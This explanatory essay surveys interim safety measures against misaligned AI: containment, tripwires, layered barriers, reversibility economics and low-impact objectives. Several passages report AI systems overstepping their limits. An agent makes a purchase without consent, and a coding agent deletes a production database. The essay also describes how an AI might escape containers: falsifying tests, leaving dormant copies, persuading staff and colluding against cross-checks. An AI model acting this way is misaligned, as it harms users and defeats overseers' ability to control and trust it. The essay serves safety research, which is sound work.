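# Limiting the irreversible damage a misaligned AI could cause before full alignment is solved

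## Irreversible damage, full alignment and the measures in between

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent this in very capable systems, which are already in wide use. Interim measures are limits that aim to keep the resulting harm survivable until the problem is solved. Developers can cut a system off from the outside world, allow it to take only actions that someone can undo, restrict it to certain jobs, and prepare to stop it and repair the damage.

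In 2025, OpenAI offered an agent called Operator, an AI system that used tools to take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. A user told Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. It bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get the user's consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods or sending emails. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describe this case alongside a more damaging one, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

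An outside observer can't easily tell whether either system had an unwanted aim or just made a mistake. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, which they think might still happen occasionally even if someone solved alignment. If they are right, some interim measures will still be needed after alignment is solved.

### What makes damage irreversible

Irreversible damage is harm that no available action can undo or adequately compensate for. Whether damage is irreversible depends as much on the circumstances as on the action that caused it, including whether there are backups, records and people with the authority to use them. For example, an engineer can recover a wiped database if they have last night's copy and the authority to load it, but without the copy the deletion may be permanent.

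Some harm can be fully undone because it comes from reversible actions, meaning those where someone with the authority and the records can restore the earlier state. Much more harm can only be compensated for, through a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. For example, nobody can unsend an email, but the sender can write a correction, and a shop can refund an unwanted order. Other harm is permanent, such as a death or the loss of the only copy of a record. AI adds its own case, the spread of a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and once copies have spread to machines outside the developer's control, the developer has no dependable way to call them back.

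In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how expensive a harm is to reverse. A felled forest can regrow at considerable expense, while 200 deaths from air pollution can't be reversed at all. He also warns against making too much of the word "irreversible". Time runs one way, so every act is irreversible on a narrow enough description, even an afternoon of tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it justifies no special precautions. On this reading, a harm must already be bad and fairly large before its permanence gives a reason for extraordinary care. Sunstein compares this to the rule in American courts that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that harm must also be serious. By that standard,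 the risk of an AI agent permanently deleting a scratch file would not justify a safety measure.

### Degrees of loss of control

The most serious cases are usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, already covers the wiped database. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the wiped database.

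Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by placing scenarios along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way, which means both keeping the system from doing further damage and halting the process it has already set off. From these they derive three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Operator's purchase and the wiped database belong here, and Stix and colleagues do not count either as loss of control proper.
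- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario of this kind an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal while people pull machines offline.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

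Stix and colleagues set the boundaries in dollars. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 United States government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the scale ends at $550 trillion. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. Of those 12, eight were bounded, four ended in extinction, and none was small enough to count as deviation.

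This is more useful as a vocabulary than as a measurement. Both axes use the same dollar estimate, so the twelve scenarios must fall along a diagonal, and the chart cannot show a harm that is severe but quick to stop. Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are inexact.

Persistence concerns stopping a harm and has little to do with repairing it. Stix and colleagues compare this to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again. One of their examples of bounded loss of control is an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing. People would eventually contain such a war, but they could not undo the deaths. Irreversible damage can therefore occur far below strict loss of control, and a measure that prevents only extinction would not prevent most of it. Stix and colleagues add that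 control may slip away gradually, so that nobody can tell when it was lost until the damage appears. This counts against any plan that waits for visible damage before acting.

### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

Full alignment is the ability to build very capable AI systems and safely get their main benefits without restricting them as if they might be hostile. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what could be achieved short of that. He focuses on superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task, and starts from two goals. The first is safety, which he limits to avoiding loss of control, an outcome in which rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. (Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" more broadly.) The second is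 access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. For Carlsmith, failing on safety means failing on the alignment problem. He calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

There are three ways not to fail. People avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but never become able to use the agents' main abilities safely. For example, they might trust the agents only with mathematical research, or run them only in extremely restrictive environments. They solve it if they build the agents, keep control, gain the benefits, and can safely get the agents to do their best work.

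Most interim measures are forms of what Carlsmith calls handling the problem, which includes restricting an AI's environment and permitting it only a short list of tasks. Capability restraint, which means choosing not to build or scale up systems beyond a level judged safe, is instead a way of avoiding the problem. Handling also strictly presupposes that superintelligent agents exist, whereas Carlsmith describes humanity at the time of his essay as still avoiding the problem, "though perhaps, not for much longer". Developers who confine present-day agents are therefore using weaker systems to practise the methods that handling would require. Much of the dispute about these measures is over how far success with weaker systems carries over to superintelligent ones, which is an open question.

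Carlsmith's "solving" is a somewhat lower bar than full alignment. He leaves the role of an AI system's motives open and expects that controlling a superintelligence's options will still play some part. He also sets aside several more exacting standards:

- Safety at all scales would require being able to go on, safely, to the most powerful agents that anyone could ever build.
- Permanent safety would require a world secure from loss of control for ever.
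- Fully competitive safety would require keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals while staying safe.
- Complete alignment would require systems that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

He doesn't insist on these because a first safe superintelligence could help with the rest, or could report that it sees no safe way to go further. Aiming for permanent safety seems to him like trying to control the future too much.

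If that is right, interim measures only have to hold until trustworthy help arrives. But they may be needed for longer than that suggests, because solving the problem, as Carlsmith defines it, does not guarantee safety for even the next few decades. One developer may solve it while another's rogue system is already loose, or while having too little power to restrain less careful competitors. Developers who had not solved the problem would then still need the limits.

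### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it is after

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. Its developer can train it to care about honest accounts, and the company can connect it to a bank account that never holds more than a few hundred pounds. The small balance caps the loss if the training failed and is a minor inconvenience if it worked. Like the balance limit, most interim measures restrict a system's options without assuming anything about its aims.

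This approach is practical because people can read a list of permissions but cannot yet determine a system's motives with any confidence. Stix and colleagues make a similar point about policy. They advise working for now on what lies outside the system, because researchers do not agree on which abilities and tendencies could lead to loss of control, or at what level. These external measures still depend on what the system can do, since a barrier holds only if the system cannot get round it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

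The measures fall into six families. Containment limits how a system can affect the world outside its environment, for example by keeping it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers run or test it. Low-impact objectives, unlike the other measures, work on the system's aims and are meant to make it avoid side effects of its own accord. Reversible-action schemes let an agent take only steps that someone can undo. Bounded deployment confines a system to set tasks, users, settings and powers. It withholds affordances, which are resources or opportunities through which a system could affect the world, such as internet access, and narrows permissions, which are authorizations to use an affordance in a given way. Plans for stopping and recovery prepare people to shut a system down and repair the harm. Capability restraint limits how able a system becomes.

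### Why irreversibility deserves extra weight

All of these measures sacrifice some money, speed or usefulness, and the case for accepting that rests largely on the damage being permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the economic reasoning with the example of a virgin redwood forest that could be preserved or clear-cut when nobody yet knows what it is worth. Preserving the forest for now leaves both choices open, and what people learn in the meantime may change the decision. The expected benefits of felling should therefore be reduced to account for the loss of that option. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea independently.

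The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus that of the best choice available today. In its worked example, a forest kept throughout yields 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while keeping it for one period and then clearing it yields 140 either way. Someone who waits can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, whereas someone who must decide at once has to choose one course for both. This reasoning does not assume risk aversion, since the rule is still to maximise the expected result.

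The same reasoning works for releasing an AI system, with invented numbers. Suppose a release gains 10 if the system is safe, which has a probability of 95%, and loses 100 if it is not. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That is better than never releasing, so a developer who compares only those two choices goes ahead. Now suppose that a delay would reveal which case holds, at the price of cutting the gain from a safe release by 1. The developer then releases a safe system for 9 and shelves an unsafe one for nothing, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. (If the developer had to pay for the delay in the unsafe case as well, the figure would be 8.5.)

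If people could recover 95% of the loss, the remaining loss from an unsafe release would be 5, and releasing now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. That is better than waiting, even though the odds of a bad system haven't changed.

| Choice | Loss is permanent | 95% of the loss is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4.5 | 9.25 |
| Wait, and learn which case holds | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 3.55 | 8.3 |

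Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the part of the loss that nobody can recover, and *c* the amount by which a delay reduces the gain from a safe release. In general, waiting to find out whether the system is safe is better than releasing it now when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If the whole loss is permanent, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.95. The two sides are equal when people can recover 81% of the damage.

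A developer who waits and learns nothing, for example because nobody runs any tests during the pause, faces the same gamble later for a smaller benefit (bottom row of the table). The OECD writes that if the ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". But even a weak test can justify waiting. If a test never condemns a safe system and catches a fraction *d* of unsafe ones, waiting is worthwhile when *dpL* > (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example with permanent loss, any test that catches more than 19% of unsafe systems meets this condition.

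Interim measures can improve these figures without a full delay. A backup or a spending cap reduces *L*. A restricted trial may reveal faults before a wider release, which raises *d*, provided the system behaves in the trial as it would outside it.

Developers can also release a system to more or fewer people, and the theory is less clear-cut for such choices of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, take it as established that one should delay an all-or-nothing commitment when it is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain and one may learn more by waiting. Earlier economists had argued that this rule often fails when the choice is continuous and the benefits are nonlinear. Narain and colleagues reply that it holds widely there too, and that the two genuine exceptions they discuss are "somewhat special". The rule is therefore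 a sound default for deciding how widely to release a system, though it has known exceptions.

A harder difficulty is that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein observes that cutting greenhouse gases uses money that cannot be recovered, and may push countries towards nuclear power, which carries its own risk of irreversible harm. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm. If a safe system would have helped to cure a disease, some patients will die during the wait, and a large enough *c* overturns the case for waiting. Under this argument, people should count the irreversible losses from every option, and the result will not always favour caution.

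The figure of −100 also obscures differences between kinds of harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) advises buying an option against irreversible harm, and proposes a separate principle for catastrophes that calls for special precautions against the worst case. His 2008 essay adds that some losses are incommensurable with money. The loss of a species differs in kind from the loss of any sum of money, even though the species' value is not infinite. He notes that this does not dictate any particular policy. But it does mean that the arithmetic above can show why permanence matters without settling how much to give up to avoid extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

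Extinction would also leave no one to learn from the mistake. Some critics of interim measures argue from this that people face a critical try with a sufficiently capable system, meaning an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. On that view, information from earlier, survivable trials is useful only if it still holds for the more capable system.

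## Containment: limiting what an AI system can reach

The main argument for containment is that developers can't find out whether an AI system is safe without running it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, think developers are very unlikely to give a system reliable safety properties on the first try, and warn that a dangerous system could do immense damage if it escaped. If the system is contained, developers can run a flawed version, find the fault and try again.

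The argument rests partly on the theory that a capable agent with almost any goal may also pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and improving itself, because these help with nearly everything else. A misaligned system would then have reasons to interfere with its own examination. Babcock and colleagues expect it to falsify tests, seek more computing power and leave dormant copies of itself behind. They suggest that even if the theory is wrong, it still describes a worst case to design against.

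They see containment as a temporary tool for developing systems with sturdier properties, such as corrigibility, a disposition to help people correct the system's faults, or at least not to resist correction. A corrigible system that had also learned what people value would not need a container.

### What a container has to block

Disconnecting a machine from the internet is not enough. Babcock and colleagues point out that this does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware, all of which a hostile system might alter. A container has several jobs:

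- It must keep the system off other computers and stop it from making lasting changes to its own hardware.
- It must keep tests, logs and monitors out of the system's reach, since otherwise their results mean little.
- It should limit what the system learns about its surroundings, such as who its researchers are, what equipment it runs on and which barriers it faces.
- It must limit what the system can communicate to people, including staff who don't know that a harmless-looking request could matter.

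Security experts usually distrust defences that depend on secrecy, but Babcock and colleagues think secrecy is more practical for AI containment because researchers control everything the contained system learns from. This reasoning applies poorly to today's language models, which developers train on vast amounts of public text. Keeping information from a system also conflicts with teaching it human values, because information about what people want is useful for manipulating them.

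A contained AI could also reach the outside world through the people who interact with it. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a confined AI in a text conversation with someone who had the power to release it, and showed that persuasion alone could be enough. A developer can screen and train the few people who need to deal with a contained system directly, but they would still be exposed to whatever persuasive skill it has.

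Babcock and colleagues set three standards for a container. It should be sound, meaning that people can come to trust it after enough independent review, even if it needs small fixes during that review. It should be broad enough to cover the different ways human-level AI might arise. And it should be usable, because researchers may disable vital parts of a container that hinders their work.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could contain a system smarter than people. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments. Hardware makes containment harder because large AI systems run on many connected machines, whereas most sandboxes were designed for one, and the graphics processors these systems use need unusually deep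 access to the computer.

### Isolation against usefulness

The tightest containers are also the least useful. Babcock and colleagues sort the options into three grades by how much they burden the people using them:

| Grade | Burden on developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little cost or inconvenience | Firewalls, virtual machines, ordinary sandboxes |
| Medium | Costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Erasing what the system has learned about its researchers between runs, extra live supervision, special hardware |
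| Heavy | Very high cost and much less useful output | A handful of yes-or-no answers, running the whole system in encrypted form, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

They doubt that light containment would hold a superintelligent system. Heavy containment might, but a developer who adopted it in a competitive race would fall behind. They therefore see the most practical hope in the middle grade, which responsible developers might accept for systems of roughly human ability. Light containment is still useful to groups that don't expect a breakthrough, because it may hold a system long enough for them to notice they have made one.

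### Narrow answers and tripwires

Some of the most restrictive designs limit a system to answering questions, making it what researchers call an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AI systems and that developers can add other precautions. It still does not consider them particularly safe, since people can fall for manipulation or come to depend on the answers.

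Narrower answers give an AI less room to manipulate the people reading them. A page of free text can hold almost any argument, threat or promise, while ten yes-or-no answers allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different replies. In the heavy version that Babcock and colleagues describe, the container also shuffles the answers before anyone reads them, to further guard against manipulation. But narrow answers also limit what the AI can be used for. A few yes-or-no answers can indicate whether a proposed drug is likely to work, but they can't give the design of a new one.

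Developers can also limit how often they use a system. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gives an example in which each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Asking a thousand questions would then be safe about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but asking a million would almost certainly lead to disaster. Turchin concludes that people should use their most powerful system only for the few problems that need it and use narrower tools for the rest. The calculation assumes that each question's risk is independent of the others, so it may mislead if the system is waiting for a particular opportunity.

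A tripwire is a monitor that shuts the system down when it detects a warning sign. Babcock and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Technical tripwires detect events such as code running where it shouldn't, which doesn't require understanding the system's reasoning. Semantic tripwires detect warning signs in the content of the system's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because most of the algorithms to be monitored did not exist yet.

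Turchin still puts great weight on them. The aim is to catch the "treacherous turn", when a system that has behaved well turns against its operators. A system can't begin hiding its thoughts before it has decided to, so there may be a brief interval in which the decision is still readable. Turchin therefore favours systems whose reasoning people can inspect, but concedes that most neural networks don't reason this way and that some may act effectively against people without a readable plan.

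Tripwires also strengthen the other barriers by limiting how many times a system can try to get past them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A system that could make 100 unnoticed attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. If a tripwire catches half of all failed attempts and each catch ends the run for good, the chance of success falls to about 2%, however long the system keeps trying. This works only if people act on the alarm, and Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. More recently, researchers have begun to design and test whole procedures for getting useful work from models that developers do not trust.

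### Layers, and what they have in common

Since any barrier may fail, the usual advice is to put several in a row. Turchin models such a scheme on nuclear power plants, with four levels:

1. The system's own design makes it fail safely, for instance by halting, and limits how far its abilities can grow. In a reactor, the physics of the core restrains the reaction in a similar way.
2. Monitors and circuit breakers stop the system at the first sign of a treacherous turn or unauthorised self-improvement, much as emergency rods stop a reaction.
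3. Isolation keeps the system away from the outside world, like the concrete building around a reactor.
4. Emergency measures try to stop a system that has already escaped. The nuclear equivalents are the exclusion zone and iodine tablets.

Turchin relies mostly on the first two levels and gives isolation perhaps a 10% chance of stopping a hostile system. The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest at the fourth level, because radioactive contamination fades with distance and time, while an escaped AI system might gain resources and become harder to stop.

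Layering barriers makes it less likely that all of them fail at once. If four barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). Even poor barriers help if there are enough of them. Turchin calculates that about 30 measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

How much a combination of safety techniques reduces risk depends on how independent their failures are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares two extremes for ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

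Most real cases probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that one shared cause defeats every barrier with probability *q*, and that otherwise each of *n* barriers fails independently with probability *p*. The joint risk is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. With *q* at one in 50 and *p* at one in ten, it works out as follows:

| Number of barriers | Joint risk if independent | Joint risk with a shared cause |
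|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

With four barriers, the risk is about one in 50, which is about 200 times what it would be if the barriers failed independently. Adding six more barely reduces it. A developer in this position should work on the shared cause of failure instead of adding more barriers.

Containment barriers are likely to fail for a shared reason when one capable adversary is trying to get past them all. Unlike a worn valve in a reactor, a hostile agent might look for a gap in the next barrier. Turchin reports a similar objection from Yudkowsky, that the chance of passing each stage depends on the agent's ability, so a sufficiently able agent gets through them all.

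Uncertainty about that ability has the same effect. Suppose nine in ten new models are too weak to defeat any of four barriers, and the tenth can defeat all four. Each barrier then fails one time in ten, as in the first example, but the chance that all four fail together is also one in ten. Measuring each barrier's failure rate separately would not distinguish the two cases. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden capability growth among the conditions that may defeat many safety techniques at once.

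Babcock and colleagues try to reduce the overlap by combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that one software flaw doesn't compromise every layer. Containment may also complement alignment training for the same reason. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, nearly all ways of training or designing a system to behave well, and tentatively concluded that many of their failure modes overlap. They called measures that limit harm from imperfectly aligned systems promising additions because they work differently, though they did not analyse them. A mediocre container can therefore add more protection than another good training method, unless a jump in capability would defeat both.

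### The claim that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle, however many layers people build. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

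Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a harm checker. The checker takes any program and any input, always finishes, and answers "true" exactly when running that program on that input would harm people. The proof shows that nobody can write one:

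1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a second program, called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, once that has finished, carries out an action that harms people.
3. If *T* halts on *I*, HaltHarm reaches the harmful action. If *T* runs for ever, it never does. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Ask the harm checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
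5. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, can receive any input from the state of the world, and can take at least one harmful action.

The proof is valid, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. The researchers add that developers could build an AI system that doesn't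 run arbitrary subroutines, in which case the proof's key assumption fails.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to tackle epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. The disagreement is therefore about how much a restricted system could achieve, which the halting problem does not settle.

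*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a restricted system can fall outside the theorem. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle answer the question by checking the output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but this would be hopelessly slow. A more practical design passes each output through a judge program and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues identify defining the judge as the main difficulty.

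The theorem also rules out only a checker that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A container that refuses to run anything lets no harmful program through and needs no predictions. But a perfectly safe checker that runs some programs and must handle arbitrary ones will sometimes block harmless ones, so safety again conflicts with usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, and say that at best these would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

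### Containing a superintelligence

The stronger case against relying on containment is practical. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating advanced AI inside simulated worlds that receive no input from outside. According to an account of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), people would have to observe the simulated minds without revealing their own reactions, since the minds could otherwise learn to manipulate their observers. But Chalmers also recognised in *The Singularity* that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless. To be useful, it must affect people somehow, and even letting them observe it lets information out.

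Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure protocol, claiming only that it "might delay" the harm. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice never to let an AI system out of its box. Following that advice would mean relying on the box forever, and Turchin notes that failure becomes more likely over time. If the risk of failure were 1% each year, a box would have about a 26% chance of failing within 30 years.

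Yampolskiy's later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), goes further and argues that no method can give people full control of advanced AI, and that partial safety is no safety at all when human survival is at stake. That standard is too strict for choosing between interim measures, since a container that halves the chance of extinction is worth having. But the standard is a reason not to treat such a container as permission to build something more dangerous.

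Limiting what a system can do is usually called capability control, and shaping its goals is called motivation selection. Both terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Capability control includes boxes, tripwires, weaker hardware and rewards that people control. Bostrom thinks it can only supplement motivation selection, and Yampolskiy cites the book for the view that it is at best temporary. Babcock and colleagues, who are among containment's main proponents, mostly agree, since they also reject it as a long-term solution.

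Nobody can reliably measure how capable a system can become before containment offers little protection. Turchin guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and controllable, and that one equal to more than a thousand could break most defences. Turchin calls the lower figure an intuitive bet.

### Using boxed systems to check one another

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes using containment to achieve alignment. Several very different superintelligent systems are kept in separate boxes, unable to communicate with people or directly with one another. Each may modify itself with the others' approval and submit a proof that it has become aligned. The others assess the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. Systems gain reputation for correct assessments and lose it for wrong ones, and the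 protocol terminates any system caught hiding messages in its submissions. A system leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

It is hard to know which assessments are correct when no human can check them. Negozio compares the problem to students who blame a missed exam on a flat tyre. If a teacher asks each student separately which tyre it was, their answers will match if the story is true and probably differ otherwise. Similarly, the protocol looks for the largest group of systems that keep agreeing, called the consistent group, and treats its majority verdict as the truth.

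Negozio proves that this works under certain assumptions. If two honest systems make independent errors at rates *a* and *b*, they agree with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *ab*, which is 82% when both rates are 10%. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. With enough cases, the two rates of agreement are easy to tell apart. With 10% error rates, ten systems and 200 assessed items, the formula gives at most about a 1% chance of misidentifying the honest group.

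The argument depends mostly on its assumption about dishonest systems, which is doubtful. Systems that all want to be released share an interest in accepting weak proofs, so they might agree far more than half of the time without communicating. Negozio argues that liars would disagree with one another, because there are endless false definitions of alignment and only one true one. But leniency is an obvious policy for each of them to choose independently. Their common motive is another shared cause of agreement that keeping them in separate boxes does not remove.

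Negozio admits several other limits. The protocol needs a great deal of computing power and includes no method for making the systems different enough and no design for the boxes. It also raises the total risk of escape, because any one of the many boxes failing is enough, whereas barriers placed one behind another would all have to fail. If each box had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among 20 boxes would be about 18%.

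## Low-impact objectives: making an AI system avoid side effects

A container restricts an AI system whatever its goals are. Developers could also change the goals so that the system has a reason to leave the rest of the world alone. This limit would still apply if the system escaped the container.

Low-impact objectives come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a reward defined by the developer. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot earns more by knocking over the vase than by going round it. The developer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains a lamp, a laptop and a cat, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

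Banning all irreversible acts would not work either, because some tasks require them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, though it can cross the room without breaking the vase. They therefore look for a general penalty that is large enough to protect the vase and small enough to let the robot cook.

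### A price on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the system's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. The value of *u* has an upper limit so that no amount of success could outweigh an enormous impact. With a good enough *R*, even a crude goal such as making paperclips would be safe, because the system would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things as they were.

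*R* is hard to define because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the world where someone switched the system on with the world where nobody did. They would describe both worlds with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values. Taking over the world would disturb many of these variables. The proposal is a thought experiment that nobody could run as a program, but later methods kept its structure of a task score minus a weighted penalty.

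### Two ways to measure impact

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let reach(*s*; *x*) be how easily the agent can get from situation *s* to situation *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, *γⁿ* if the quickest route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. The discount *γ* is a number such as 0.9, which makes distant situations count as harder to reach. The penalty for being in situation *s* is:

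*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σₓ max(reach(*s*′; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible situations, and *s*′ is the baseline situation. The penalty is how much harder each situation *x* is to reach from the agent's current situation than from the baseline, averaged over all *N* situations. Situations that have become easier to reach count as zero. The agent maximises its task reward minus *β* times this penalty, where *β* plays the same role as *μ* above.

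Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of situations. The developer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't meant to pursue, and the agent loses reward for changing how well it could pursue them:

*r*ₐᵤₚ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

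Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal. The denominator puts the penalty on a standard scale, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

This method counts gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals. Counting only losses would leave an agent unpenalised when it becomes much better at achieving almost any goal, which probably means it has gained power, or when it avoids being switched off and so keeps abilities it would otherwise lose.

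A vase is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it can stand on the left shelf, the right shelf or the table, or lie broken on the floor. One step moves it to any other place or breaks it, and nothing mends it. It starts on the left shelf and would stay there if the robot did nothing. With *γ* = 0.9, the reachability of each arrangement is:

| Arrangement | Robot does nothing | Robot moves vase to right shelf | Robot breaks vase |
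|---|---|---|---|
| On the left shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the right shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| On the table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Average loss (relative reachability)** | 0 | 0.025 | 0.7 |
| **Average change (attainable utility)** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.725 |

For the broken vase, the losses are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which total 2.8 and average 0.7. The average loss from moving the vase is about a twenty-eighth as large, because the robot can put it back. In the last row, each arrangement is an auxiliary goal, and the measure is a simple average of the changes, without the scaling. The two measures then differ only in whether gains count.

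Suppose that walking through the vase earns a reward of 10 and walking round it earns 9. The robot goes round if 0.7*β* is more than 1, so *β* must be above about 1.4. If making an omelette also earns 10, and breaking the eggs carries the same penalty of 0.7, the robot cooks as long as *β* is below about 14.3. Any *β* between these two values gives the right behaviour in both cases.

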